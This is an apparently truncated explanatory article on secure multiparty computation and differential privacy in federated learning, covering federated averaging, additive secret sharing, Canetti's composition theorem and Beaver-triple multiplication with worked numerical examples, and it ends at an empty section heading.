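# What secure multiparty computation guarantees in federated learning, and what the trained model still reveals

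## Federated training, secure computation and two kinds of privacy

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each party keeps its own records, computes on them locally and sends out only a proposed change to the model. Google introduced the method for phones in 2016. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists some later uses: next-word prediction on Google's Android keyboard (Gboard), personalised speech recognition at Apple, and joint training by hospitals on medical records and by banks on payment fraud.

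Secure multiparty computation (MPC), a branch of cryptography dating from the 1980s, lets parties compute an agreed function of their private inputs, with each party learning only its own output. A federation can use MPC to hide what its members exchange during training. A proof that this exchange is secure does not establish how much the finished model reveals about the data it was trained on.

### One round of federated averaging

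A model here is a long list of numbers, called weights, and training means adjusting the weights until the model's predictions fit known examples. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) set out federated averaging, the procedure that most later systems build on. At the start of a round, a server picks some of the clients (the parties with data) and sends them the current weights, $w_t$.

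Each client then trains on its own examples. It takes a small batch, computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the prediction error rises fastest, and moves the weights a short step the opposite way. After one or more passes over its data, client $k$ has new weights $w_{t+1}^k$ and returns them to the server. These changed weights, or the gradient itself in simpler variants, are the client's update. The server averages what comes back and gives more say to clients with more data:

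$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples on client $k$ and $n$ is the total over the participating clients. If a client with 300 examples returns 0.2 for some weight and a client with 100 examples returns 0.6, the new value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. The server sends the new model out and the next round begins.

Federated training varies widely in scale. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives typical figures of 50 to 5,000 phones per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds per model for what it calls the cross-device setting. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations, usually between 2 and 100 of them, and each may take part in every round.

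Keeping raw data where it was collected does not guarantee privacy, because an update depends on the data that produced it. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote. If a language model represents text only by which words occur in it, and a phone sends the gradient over everything its owner has typed, the non-zero entries show exactly which words the owner used. *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a post from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), describes an attack that recovered nearly perfect copies of training images from the updates alone.

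### Data split by rows or by columns

Federated averaging requires that every client can train a complete model alone. Three hospitals that record the same measurements for different patients can do so. If their records were in one table, each hospital would own some of the rows, which the literature calls a horizontal split.

Data can also be split vertically, so that organisations hold different columns about the same people. *Data Distribution in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a bank that holds transaction data and a credit reporting agency that holds credit scores. Before training, they must work out which of their records belong to the same person, preferably without showing each other the rest of their customer lists. The training itself is harder. Suppose the model scores a customer by multiplying each column by a weight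 and adding the results. Each organisation can compute its own part of the total, but the prediction error depends on the whole total. The gradient for the bank's weights is that error, which depends on both organisations' data, multiplied by the bank's own columns.

Neither organisation can therefore take a training step alone. They can exchange unprotected intermediate results, which leaks information, or carry out the multiplication under cryptographic protection. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem in neural networks, where each client turns its columns into an intermediate representation and a shared model processes all the representations together.

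### Who might be curious

Whether a protocol protects privacy depends on whom the data need protecting from. Avent and colleagues classify the parties who might learn about the data by what each can see. The server receives every message from clients in every round. A client receives the current model in each round it joins, so it can compare successive versions. Engineers may have access to the models from many training runs. Once the model is in use, members of the public can query it or, if it runs on their own device, read its weights. A system may protect data strongly against one of these parties but not at all against another. For example, it can add noise to the models it releases to engineers while letting its server read every client's update.

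In cryptography, a party's view of a protocol run consists of its own inputs, its random choices and the messages it receives. Parties that pool their views form a coalition. *FastSecAgg* (2020), a protocol for adding up updates, aims to ensure that the joint view of the server and up to a fixed number of clients reveals nothing about the other clients' updates beyond what the sum implies.

An honest-but-curious party (also called semi-honest or passive) follows the protocol but tries to learn from everything it sees. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Federated Learning in Practice* that this models an attacker inside the server who cannot deploy new code but can store all the data that arrives and analyse it at leisure. A malicious or active party may deviate from the protocol in any way, for instance by sending false values or tampering with the training.

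Protocols that are secure only against honest-but-curious parties have lower overhead, and whether they suffice depends on who takes part. Jin and colleagues use them because separate organisations run the servers in their design, and these organisations would risk legal penalties and damage to their reputation by cheating. Assuming that participants won't cheat is reasonable for banks under contract, but less so for millions of phones, any of which may have a compromised operating system.

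### Secret shares and secure computation

Much of MPC rests on secret shares, pieces of a value split so that too few pieces reveal nothing about it. In additive secret sharing, the pieces are random numbers that add up to the value, using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. For example, with a limit of 100, the owner of the value 7 can share it among three parties by drawing two numbers at random from 0 to 99, say 41 and 92, and choosing the third so that the total wraps around to 7. The third piece is 74, because 41 + 92 + 74 = 207, which leaves 7 once the hundreds are dropped. Each party receives one piece. Two parties who pool 41 and 92 learn nothing about the secret, because every value from 0 to 99 remains possible, each with a different third piece, and they were equally likely to receive that pair whatever the secret was.

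The parties can add shared values without reassembling them. Let a second owner share the value 12 as 65, 30 and 17. Each party adds the two pieces it holds:

| | First party | Second party | Third party | Total, hundreds dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 7 | 41 | 92 | 74 | 7 |
| Shares of 12 | 65 | 30 | 17 | 12 |
| Sum of the two shares | 6 | 22 | 91 | 19 |

If the parties announce 6, 22 and 91, anyone can work out that the sum is 19. The sum is then an opened value, meaning one the protocol reveals in the clear, while the shares of 7 and 12 stay with the parties that hold them. NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* describes secure aggregation that works this way. Each client splits its update into shares and distributes them, each participant adds up the shares it holds, and the server combines the results into the sum of the updates without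 seeing any individual update. Real systems use a much larger limit and first round the weights to whole numbers.

Multiplication takes more work because the product of two shared values contains terms such as 41 × 30, whose factors are held by different parties, so the parties have to communicate. Once they can both add and multiply, they can in principle compute any function. Avent and colleagues note that cryptographers have known for decades how to do this securely, even against malicious parties, but that general-purpose solutions are often too slow to use. Designers therefore build specialised protocols from small parts, and a composition theorem lets them derive the security of the whole from the security of the parts.

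MPC protocols are judged against an imaginary outsider whom every party trusts. The parties give this outsider their inputs, and the outsider computes the function and gives each party its output. An MPC protocol is secure if a coalition of parties learns no more from running it than it would from dealing with the outsider.

Secure hardware can serve a similar purpose, and Google uses it for Gboard. Phones used to compute gradients and rely on secure aggregation to hide them. In the system that Daly and colleagues described in 2026, phones instead upload encrypted training examples, which only programs with public code can process, inside protected processors on the server. The drawback, as NIST points out for hardware of this kind, is that everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

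### Input privacy and output privacy

A system has input privacy if nobody learns anything about the inputs beyond the specified outputs, and output privacy if those outputs reveal little about any one person or client. MPC provides input privacy. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) defines input privacy for the averaging of updates as the requirement that a coalition learn nothing more about the other clients' updates than it can infer from its own inputs and the output it observes. The guarantee does not limit what a coalition can infer from the output, which can be a great deal.

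Five clients each hold one number and use a perfectly secure protocol to compute the average, which it outputs as 4.6. Four of the clients pool their numbers, which sum to 18. The total for all five is 5 × 4.6 = 23, so the four can work out that the fifth client holds 23 − 18 = 5.

The exposure here comes from the function that the clients agreed to compute, so better cryptography cannot prevent it. No message leaked anything, since the trusted outsider would have announced the same 4.6 and the four clients would have done the same subtraction. A coalition of three clients does less damage because it learns only the sum of the other two numbers.

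Byrd and Polychroniadou (2020), in *Differentially Private Secure Multi-Party Computation for Federated Learning in Financial Applications*, use the same example of employees averaging their salaries to explain that if all clients but one collude during training, they can recover the last client's exact model weights. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) acknowledges that this holds for any secure sum, but calls the case hardly realistic when clients are many and geographically scattered. That seems fair for a keyboard app with thousands of phones in a round, but in a federation of five banks, collusion among four is much easier to imagine.

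Avent and colleagues distinguish between *how* the parties compute a function, which MPC addresses, and *what* they compute. They address the second question with differential privacy.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a bound on how much one record or one client can change the distribution of a computation's outputs. The computation has to involve chance, usually in the form of added noise, or there would be no distribution to speak of. A randomised algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

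$$P(\mathcal{A}(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\mathcal{A}(D') \in S) + \delta.$$

Adjacent datasets differ by one unit of data. With δ at zero and ε at 0.1, including that unit can make any outcome at most about 1.11 times as likely. With ε at 1, the factor is about 2.72. The term δ allows probabilities to exceed this limit slightly, and designers keep it tiny.

In the five-client example, suppose each number must lie between 0 and 10, so that one client can shift the sum by at most 10. The Laplace mechanism, a standard method, then adds random noise with an average size of 10/ε to the sum. At ε = 1, the coalition of four can estimate the fifth client's number only as 5 plus or minus about 10, provided it does not know the noise, so it learns almost nothing. But the noise also shifts the published average by about 2, a large error on a true value of 4.6. With 5,000 clients, the same noise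 would shift the average by only about 0.002, which is negligible.

The meaning of ε depends on which unit of data one chooses to protect. Under record-level protection, adjacent datasets differ in a single record. Under client-level protection, they differ in all of one client's data, which is a stronger requirement at the same ε because a client may contribute many records. Client-level protection is the natural choice for phones, where a client is roughly a person. For hospitals, it would hide whether an entire hospital took part, which may be more than anyone needs and requires more noise. Record-level protection covers one record at a time, so if a patient has ten records, an ε of 1 for each becomes an ε of 10 for all ten together.

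The strength of the guarantee also depends on the size of ε. Daly and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google had launched more than thirty Gboard language models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69, at a δ of $10^{-10}$. Leaving δ aside, one phone's data can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely at the low end of that range, and at most about 880,000 times as likely at the high end. These are worst-case limits, and real leakage may be far smaller, but a bound as loose as the second gives little assurance on its own. The guarantees also assumed that the server would add the noise honestly.

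DP most directly limits membership inference, the attempt to determine from a system's outputs whether a given record or client was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the key threats to federated learning. The attacker has to distinguish the outputs of $\mathcal{A}(D)$ from those of $\mathcal{A}(D')$, which gets closer to guessing as ε and δ shrink.

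## What the composition theorem proves, and under which conditions

Training a model under MPC can take billions of secure multiplications, too many to check the whole protocol's privacy message by message, so designers rely on a composition theorem. *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* (Canetti, 2000) proves a general one in two forms, Theorem 5 and Corollary 7. Theorem 5 shows that replacing a trusted party with secure sub-protocols leaks nothing new. Only Corollary 7 establishes that the finished protocol hides everything except its output, and it requires an extra premise that a protocol can easily fail to meet.

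### Security by comparison with a trusted party

Informally, a protocol is private if a coalition learns nothing from it beyond its own outputs, but "learns nothing" is hard to define precisely. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) uses encryption to show why. An eavesdropper who already knows that a message is in English can still say something true about its content after intercepting the encrypted message, although the interception contributed nothing. Cryptographers therefore compare two eavesdroppers, one who has the encrypted message and one who doesn't. The encryption is secure if the second can work out as much as the first.

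Security definitions for MPC compare the real protocol with an imaginary outsider whom every party trusts, usually called the trusted party. The ideal functionality is the function the trusted party computes, together with the rule for who gets which output. A protocol is private if some algorithm, called the simulator, can reproduce a coalition's view of the real protocol from only the coalition's inputs and outputs. The coalition can then compute nothing from its view that it couldn't have computed from those inputs and outputs without running the protocol.

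Adding 7 and 12 from additive shares, with totals wrapping around at 100, has a simple simulator. Suppose two of the three parties, neither of whom owns an input, pool their views. They hold the shares 41 and 92 of one secret and 65 and 30 of the other, and they see the third party announce 91. The output is 19. The simulator receives only this output and draws four shares at random from 0 to 99. If it draws 41, 92, 65 and 30, the coalition's own announcements must be 6 and 22, so it sets the third party's announcement to 91, the only value that brings the total to 19. It completes any other draw in the same way, and each view is exactly as likely as in a real run. Since the simulator never uses 7 or 12, the view cannot help the coalition distinguish 7 + 12 from 9 + 10.

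In symbols, let $x$ stand for the inputs of all parties, $x_C$ for the inputs of a coalition $C$, and $f_C(x)$ for the outputs that the coalition should receive. A protocol $\pi$ computes $f$ privately against coalitions of up to $t$ parties if each such coalition has a simulator $S_C$ for which, on every input $x$,

$$\big(S_C(x_C, f_C(x)),\; f(x)\big) \;\equiv\; \big(\text{view}^{\pi}_C(x),\; \text{output}^{\pi}(x)\big).$$

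The sign $\equiv$ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. Cryptographers often use weaker requirements. Statistical security allows the distributions to differ by a tiny amount. Computational security allows them to differ a good deal, as long as no efficient algorithm can tell them apart. This is the strongest guarantee possible when a protocol relies on ciphers that unlimited computing power would break. Canetti's paper covers all three cases, and its composition theorem for the computational case was the first under any definition of security.

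The definition also limits the simulator's running time to a polynomial in that of the coalition. Canetti illustrates why with two parties who want to compute $g(x \oplus y)$, where $\oplus$ combines two strings of bits and $g$ is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The parties announce $x$ and $y$ to each other. A simulator with unlimited time could reverse $g$, recover the other party's input from the output and reproduce the announcement, so this protocol would count as private. But in the real run each party learns the other's input without the infeasible computation needed to recover it from the output.

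All of this concerns honest-but-curious coalitions. Canetti also gives a stronger definition for parties that deviate from the protocol, and the composition theorem has a version for each definition.

### Functions that involve chance

The formula above compares pairs, each consisting of a view and the outputs of all parties. Lindell shows that for a deterministic function, it is enough to check separately that the outputs are correct and that a simulator can reproduce each view.

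For randomised functions, the shortcut of checking views and outputs separately fails. In an example of Canetti's, party A should output a random bit and party B should output nothing, but the protocol has A also send the bit to B. B's view is then a single random bit, which a simulator can match perfectly by tossing its own coin, even though B has learned A's output. Comparing B's view and A's output jointly exposes the leak, because the two bits always agree in the real protocol, while the simulator's bit agrees with the one the trusted party gave to A only half the time. In Lindell's version, two parties should each receive an independent random sample of their combined data. A protocol that gives both of them the same sample passes the separate test but fails the joint one.

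Differentially private training computes a randomised function, because it adds noise. Suppose a server should receive a sum plus noise, but a flawed protocol shows the noise to one client. The noise looks harmless by itself, but if the client and the server later share what they saw, or if the server publishes its result, subtracting the noise gives the exact sum. The joint comparison detects this flaw, provided that $f(x)$ stands for the same random draw in both places where it occurs on the left of the formula.

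### The hybrid model

Canetti's theorem applies to protocols built in layers. The designer begins with a high-level protocol $\pi$ in the hybrid model, where the parties send each other messages and can also call a trusted party for chosen sub-tasks $f_1, \dots, f_m$. In a training protocol, $f_1$ might multiply two secret-shared numbers and $f_2$ might find which of two such numbers is larger. At each call, every party gives the trusted party its input for the sub-task. The trusted party then computes the result, using fresh randomness if the sub-task needs any, and gives each party its output.

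The designer then replaces the trusted party with real protocols $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_m$, one for each sub-task. Where $\pi$ calls for $f_i$, each party saves its state in $\pi$ and runs $\rho_i$ on the input it would have sent to the trusted party. When $\rho_i$ finishes, the party returns to $\pi$ and treats the result as the trusted party's answer. The composed protocol, written $\pi^{\rho_1,\dots,\rho_m}$ or simply $\pi^\rho$, needs no trusted party.

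### Theorem 5 and Corollary 7

To state the theorem, Canetti represents the coalition by an adversary, an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ that receives the coalition's view and can output anything, including the entire view. $\text{EXEC}_{\pi^\rho,\mathcal{A}}$ is the joint distribution of the adversary's output and the outputs of all parties outside the coalition when they run $\pi^\rho$. $\text{EXEC}^{f_1,\dots,f_m}_{\pi,\mathcal{A}}$ is the corresponding distribution for the hybrid protocol.

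Theorem 5, in its version for honest-but-curious coalitions, has two premises. The protocol $\pi$ makes at most one call to the trusted party in any round, and each $\rho_i$ computes $f_i$ privately against coalitions of up to $t$ parties, where $t$ is smaller than the total number of parties. Then for every adversary $\mathcal{A}$ that observes up to $t$ parties in the composed protocol, there is an adversary $\mathcal{A}_\pi$ for the hybrid protocol, with a running time polynomial in that of $\mathcal{A}$, such that

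$$\text{EXEC}^{f_1,\dots,f_m}_{\pi,\mathcal{A}_\pi} \;\equiv\; \text{EXEC}_{\pi^\rho,\mathcal{A}}.$$

A coalition can therefore get nothing from the real protocol that it could not also have got from the hybrid one. The theorem assumes nothing about the privacy of $\pi$, so it holds even if $\pi$ instructs every party to broadcast its data.

Corollary 7 adds the missing premise that $\pi$, in the hybrid model, computes some target function $g$ privately against coalitions of up to $t$ parties. This means that a simulator with only the coalition's inputs and outputs for $g$ can reproduce everything the coalition sees in $\pi$, including every answer from the trusted party. Then $\pi^\rho$ also computes $g$ privately against the same coalitions. The two-party version in *Communication Complexity and Secure Function Evaluation* (Naor and Nissim, 2001) makes the premise harder to overlook. In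 that paper, a protocol "privately reduces" $g$ to $f$ only if it computes $g$ privately while calling $f$, and the composition theorem assumes such a reduction.

### How the proof works

Canetti proves Theorem 5 by splitting the adversary into parts. Let $\pi$ be a protocol that calls a function $f$ once, let $\rho$ be the protocol that replaces this call, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be any adversary that observes the composed protocol.

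When $\rho$ begins, the internal state of $\mathcal{A}$ includes everything it has seen so far. Canetti treats the part of $\mathcal{A}$ that is active during $\rho$ as a separate adversary, $\mathcal{A}_\rho$. This adversary takes the state of $\mathcal{A}$ at the start of $\rho$ as its input, runs $\mathcal{A}$ until $\rho$ ends, and outputs the resulting state. It observes only $\rho$. Because $\rho$ is private, $\mathcal{A}_\rho$ has a simulator $S_\rho$, which uses the coalition's inputs and outputs for $f$ to generate end states with the right distribution.

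The new adversary $\mathcal{A}_\pi$ must work in the hybrid protocol, which has no messages of $\rho$. It runs $\mathcal{A}$ unchanged up to the call, pauses it, and gives $S_\rho$ the current state of $\mathcal{A}$ and the answer that the coalition receives from the trusted party. The simulator $S_\rho$ returns a simulated end state. $\mathcal{A}_\pi$ then restarts $\mathcal{A}$ from that state and runs it to the end of $\pi$, as if a real run of $\rho$ had taken place.

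The composed and hybrid protocols are identical up to the call. Because $\rho$ is private, the state of $\mathcal{A}$ and the other parties' answers have the same joint distribution in both protocols when the call ends. Everyone then follows the same instructions in both, so the final outputs also have the same distribution. If $\pi$ makes many calls, we apply this argument to each in order, with a separate run of the appropriate simulator for each call.

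The proof relies on two details of the definition. First, $\rho$ has to be private whatever the adversary already knows, since by the thousandth call the adversary has seen 999 others. Canetti ensures this by giving every adversary an arbitrary extra input at the start. Second, the comparison has to be joint, even if $g$ is deterministic, because the parties outside the coalition later use their answers from the call. A simulated state that matched the coalition's answers but not the other parties' might go unnoticed at first and then contradict a message several rounds later.

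Corollary 7 follows in one line. The privacy of $\pi$ supplies a simulator $S$ for $\mathcal{A}_\pi$. If $\text{IDEAL}_{g,S}$ is the joint distribution of outputs when a trusted party computes $g$ directly, then

$$\text{IDEAL}_{g,S} \;\equiv\; \text{EXEC}^{f_1,\dots,f_m}_{\pi,\mathcal{A}_\pi} \;\equiv\; \text{EXEC}_{\pi^\rho,\mathcal{A}}.$$

Theorem 5 gives the equality on the right, and the one on the left is the extra premise.

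### A leak built from secure multiplications

A protocol with three inputs is enough to show how the two results differ. Three parties hold the whole numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$, and want to learn the product $g = xyz$ and nothing else. They run a secure multiplication protocol on $x$ and $y$ and reveal the product $u = xy$ to everyone. Then they run it again on $u$ and $z$ and reveal the result.

Let $x = 3$, $y = 5$ and $z = 0$. The output is 0, but the holder of $z$ also sees $u = 15$. A simulator for this party would have to produce 15 from only the input 0 and the output 0. If the other inputs were $x = 2$ and $y = 7$, the simulator would receive the same two zeros but have to produce 14. No algorithm can produce the correct value in both cases, so the protocol does not compute $xyz$ privately. The holder of $x$ learns even more. It should learn from the output only that $y$ or $z$ is zero,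 but it can divide 15 by its own 3 and find that $y$ is 5.

Both multiplications were secure, and Theorem 5 applies to both. It proves that the real protocol reveals no more than the hybrid protocol, which reveals 15. Corollary 7 doesn't apply because its extra premise is false.

Opening $u$ violates the definition, which covers every input and every coalition up to the threshold, because the holder of $x$ learns $y$ from $u$ whatever $z$ is. A designer who considered only the holder of $z$ and only non-zero inputs would miss this, since that party can already work out $u$ by dividing the output by $z$. With $z = 2$, for example, the output is 30 and $u$ is 30 ÷ 2.

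One remedy is to keep $u$ secret-shared. The sub-task then takes shares of two numbers and gives each party a fresh random share of their product. A coalition below the threshold sees only random numbers, which a simulator can generate on its own. Naor and Nissim use shared inputs and outputs for all their sub-protocols, which is why they can combine sub-protocols of quite different designs in one computation.

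Alternatively, the parties can include the leaked value in the target function by defining it as the pair $(xy, xyz)$. The simulator then receives $u$ as part of the output and doesn't have to generate it. Corollary 7 now applies to the same messages as before, but the guarantee is weaker. According to Canetti, an earlier composition theorem by Donald Beaver covered only protocols of this type, in which all intermediate results are part of the output. A federated protocol that reveals the sum of the updates after every round must likewise count each sum as an output.

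### Conditions on the calls

Both results require that the calls don't overlap: no party may go back to $\pi$ until every party has finished the current sub-protocol. Canetti gives an example with three parties, A, B and C, in which steps that are each secure alone become insecure when they overlap. C should learn B's input, and then B should learn A's input. The sub-protocol that delivers B's input to C takes several rounds, but A's part in it ends after one. If A then sends its input to B without waiting for the others to finish, a malicious B can choose what to pass to C based on what A sent.

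This is inconvenient for machine learning, because the multiplications within one layer of a network are independent and engineers would like to run them in parallel. A designer can still do so under the theorem by defining a single sub-task that multiplies, say, a thousand pairs of numbers at once, and proving that the protocol for the whole batch is private. The batch then counts as one call.

Every sub-protocol must be secure against coalitions of up to $t$ parties. If the multiplication protocol withstands coalitions of two parties but the comparison protocol withstands only single parties, the composed protocol is guaranteed to be secure only against single parties. The version of Theorem 5 above also assumes that the coalition's members are fixed before the run begins. This matters for a protocol Lindell describes, which randomly picks a committee of about $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ parties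 to do the computation for everyone. With 10,000 parties and a committee of 100, an attacker who controls 3,000 parties from the start will almost certainly not control the whole committee, but one who can wait for the draw and then break into those 100 machines will. Canetti also proves a composition theorem for attackers who can choose their targets during the run, but the sub-protocols must meet a stronger definition of security, and it is harder to prove that they do.

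Each call must use fresh randomness. Suppose the owner of the secrets 7 and 12 shares both modulo 100 and reuses the random shares 41 and 92. The last share is then 74 for the first secret and 79 for the second. A party that receives both can subtract them and learn that the secrets differ by 5, although either share alone would reveal nothing. Lindell raises a subtler case, in which a protocol relies on a random string that all parties can read. If many runs share one string, they are no longer independent and the theorem does not cover them. The designer must either generate a new string for each run or define a single functionality that includes all the runs and prove a protocol secure for it.

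Canetti also assumes, to keep the exposition simple, that the number and timing of the calls do not depend on the inputs, though he sketches ways around this restriction. The restriction matters in training because many programs stop once the error on some test data is low enough. If a secure protocol stops after 40 rounds on one dataset and 90 on another, every party can count the rounds, so a simulator has to know the number. The parties must either fix the number in advance or treat it as part of the output.

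### Protocols that run at the same time

A designer can enforce sequential calls within one protocol, but not across all the other programs that its parties may be running. *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols* (Canetti, 2006) collects examples of protocols that are secure alone but fail when two runs overlap. In one example, a prover tries to convince a verifier that it knows a secret without disclosing it. The protocol starts with a sound proof, then adds a strange final stage. The prover sends a puzzle that only the prover can solve, and the verifier replies with an attempted solution and a puzzle of its own. If the attempt is correct, the prover reveals the secret. Otherwise, the prover solves the verifier's puzzle.

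This is safe in a single run because the verifier cannot solve the prover's puzzle or recognise a correct solution to its own puzzle. If two runs are open at once, a cheating verifier can take the puzzle it received in the first run and submit it as its own in the second. The prover solves it, the verifier returns the solution in the first run, and the prover reveals the secret.

The older definition misses such attacks because it treats a protocol run as a single step. The adversary can receive outside information before the run and pass information on afterwards, but can do neither during the run. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) removes this restriction. Its definition includes an environment, an algorithm that represents everything outside the protocol, including other protocols, their attackers and their users. The environment chooses the parties' inputs, receives their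 outputs and can exchange information with the adversary at any point during the run. At the end, it guesses whether it interacted with the real protocol or with the ideal functionality and a simulator. A protocol is universally composable if no environment can guess noticeably better than chance.

Protocols that pass this test remain secure in any number of simultaneous runs and alongside arbitrary other protocols, including ones written later. The framework also allows functionalities that keep state and accept new inputs that depend on earlier outputs. This suits federated training, where clients compute each update from the previous round's model.

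The stronger guarantee is harder to achieve. Many older proofs use a simulator that rewinds the adversary, returning it to an earlier point and trying again until the simulation succeeds. The simulator cannot rewind an environment that has already received a message, so these proofs no longer work. According to Canetti's tutorial, universally composable protocols exist for essentially every task if most parties are honest, and some of the classical MPC protocols qualify with suitable encryption. Without an honest majority, many basic two-party tasks are impossible to carry out with this guarantee unless the parties have some trusted set-up, such as a public random string that none of them could influence.

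For honest-but-curious parties, the practical difference is smaller than the examples suggest, because the verifier with the two puzzles and the party B that adapts its message both deviate from their instructions. Universal composability also does not fix the protocol that opens $u = xy$, which reveals the value 15 to everyone regardless of the number or order of runs.

### How small errors add up

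Many practical protocols have simulators that are slightly inaccurate. For example, a common way to hide a number is to add a random number drawn from a much larger range. If the secret is below $2^{20}$ and the random number is uniform between 0 and $2^{60} - 1$, the total reveals almost nothing about the secret. But in rare cases the total is $2^{60}$ or more, which is impossible if the secret is zero. A simulator that isn't given the secret can't reproduce the frequency of these cases exactly.

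Cryptographers measure such an error by the statistical distance between the real and the simulated distribution. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$\text{SD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|,$$

which is also the largest difference that any event can have between its two probabilities. In the masking example, the distance is below $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion.

Canetti shows that the errors of a composed protocol at worst add up. If $\pi$ has error $\delta$ in the hybrid model, and the protocol $\rho_i$ has error $\delta_i$ and runs $v_i$ times, then the composed protocol has an error of at most

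$$\delta + \sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i\,\delta_i.$$

In the proof, each time $\mathcal{A}_\pi$ uses a simulator in place of a real sub-protocol, the distribution of states moves by at most $\delta_i$, and the steps between calls cannot increase the distance.

With a billion calls at an error of $2^{-40}$ each, and a hybrid protocol with no error of its own, the bound is $10^9 \times 2^{-40}$, or about 0.0009. If a coalition could guess some fact about a client with probability 0.5 in the ideal process, it can do so with probability at most about 0.5009 after watching the real protocol. The true figure may be far lower. This bound is separate from the privacy losses of DP, which accumulate by other rules and measure what the outputs reveal.

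Training reaches a billion calls quickly. A fully connected network with a million weights uses each weight at least once per training example, so the first thousand examples take at least a billion multiplications. After a million examples, the count reaches a trillion and the bound rises to 0.91, which guarantees almost nothing. Designers therefore have to choose the error per multiplication based on the length of the whole training run. At $2^{-80}$ per call, the errors from a trillion calls add up to less than $10^{-12}$.

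## Secure multiplication and the training step built from it

Almost every sub-protocol in secure training multiplies secret-shared numbers at least once. Addition is easier because each party just adds the shares it holds, as in the earlier example of 7 + 12, and sends nothing. The parties can also multiply a shared value by a public constant without communicating, since tripling every share triples the total.

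Multiplication needs communication, as noted earlier, because different parties hold the factors of some terms. If two servers hold additive shares $x = x_0 + x_1$ and $y = y_0 + y_1$, then

$$xy = x_0y_0 + x_0y_1 + x_1y_0 + x_1y_1.$$

The two middle terms combine a share from each server, so the servers have to exchange something that depends on their shares without revealing them.

### Beaver's method

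Donald Beaver solved this problem in 1991 with random numbers prepared in advance. Before anyone knows $x$ and $y$, a dealer picks random numbers $a$ and $b$, computes $c = ab$, and gives the servers shares of all three. Cryptographers call this a Beaver triple. To multiply $x$ and $y$, the servers open the differences $d = x - a$ and $e = y - b$. Since $x = a + d$ and $y = b + e$,

$$xy = (a+d)(b+e) = c + d\,b + e\,a + de.$$

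Once $d$ and $e$ are public, the right-hand side contains only public multiples of shared values and the public number $de$. Each server can therefore compute its share of the product locally, and one of them adds $de$.

In the following example, all numbers wrap around at 101, and the servers multiply 7 by 12:

| | First server | Second server | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 41 | 67 | 7 |
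| $y$ | 65 | 48 | 12 |
| $a$ | 80 | 51 | 30 |
| $b$ | 17 | 38 | 55 |
| $c = ab$ | 90 | 45 | 34 |
| $d = x - a$ (opened) | 62 | 16 | 78 |
| $e = y - b$ (opened) | 48 | 10 | 58 |
| $xy$ | 76 | 8 | 84 |

The first server computes 90 + 78 × 17 + 58 × 80 + 78 × 58, which is 76 modulo 101. The second computes 45 + 78 × 38 + 58 × 51, which is 8 modulo 101. Together they hold shares of 84, and neither has learned 7, 12 or 84.

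The opened differences reveal nothing because $a$ and $b$ are uniformly random. If $x$ were 20, the servers would still open 78 if $a$ were 43, and $a$ is as likely to be 43 as 30.

In the formal proof, the ideal functionality takes shares of $x$ and $y$ and returns fresh random shares of $xy$. The simulator for the first server receives that server's input shares, 41 and 65, and its output share, 76. It draws four random numbers, for the server's shares of $a$ and $b$ and for $d$ and $e$. If it draws 80, 17, 78 and 58, the formula gives 90 for the server's share of $c$ and 16 and 10 for the second server's messages, as in the table. Each possible draw, taken together with the second server's output share, is exactly as likely as in a real run. If the dealer's numbers are truly random, the simulation is exact, so no error accumulates over billions of calls.

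*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) requires a fresh mask for every value, because a reused mask, like a reused random share, would reveal the difference between two secrets. Reusing a mask for the same value is harmless, because the servers only see the same number twice. This is useful in training, which multiplies the same data by new weights in every pass. But the multiplications then share randomness, so to apply the composition theorem, a designer has to treat all the products with that data as one functionality.

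Beaver's method also works for matrices, with random matrices $A$ and $B$ and their product in place of $a$, $b$ and $c$. To multiply a 128 × 100 matrix by a column of 100 numbers, the servers open 12,900 differences. They would open 25,600 if they used a separate triple for each of the 12,800 products.

*GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) relies on a dealer to produce the triples. The dealer never sees any input but must not collude with either server. Additively homomorphic encryption can replace the dealer. It lets anyone add two encrypted numbers, or multiply one by a known number, without the decryption key, and the result stays encrypted. The first server encrypts its share $x_0 = 41$ under its own key and sends it to the second server. The second server multiplies it by $y_1 = 48$ inside the encryption, adds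 a large random number $r$ and returns the result. The first server decrypts 41 × 48 + $r$, the second keeps $-r$, and these two numbers are shares of the missing term $x_0y_1$. The servers can multiply this way directly or use the method beforehand to make triples. Both options involve the extra work of arithmetic on encrypted numbers that are thousands of bits long.

Encryption can also be used throughout a training run. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Training in IoT Aggregation Scenarios* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) trains logistic regression and two other kinds of model, using one encryption scheme for additions and another for multiplications. Two more building blocks allow the output of one operation to be the input to the next, and the paper uses Canetti's theorem to combine them. It does not cover what the finished model reveals.

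### Three servers with overlapping shares

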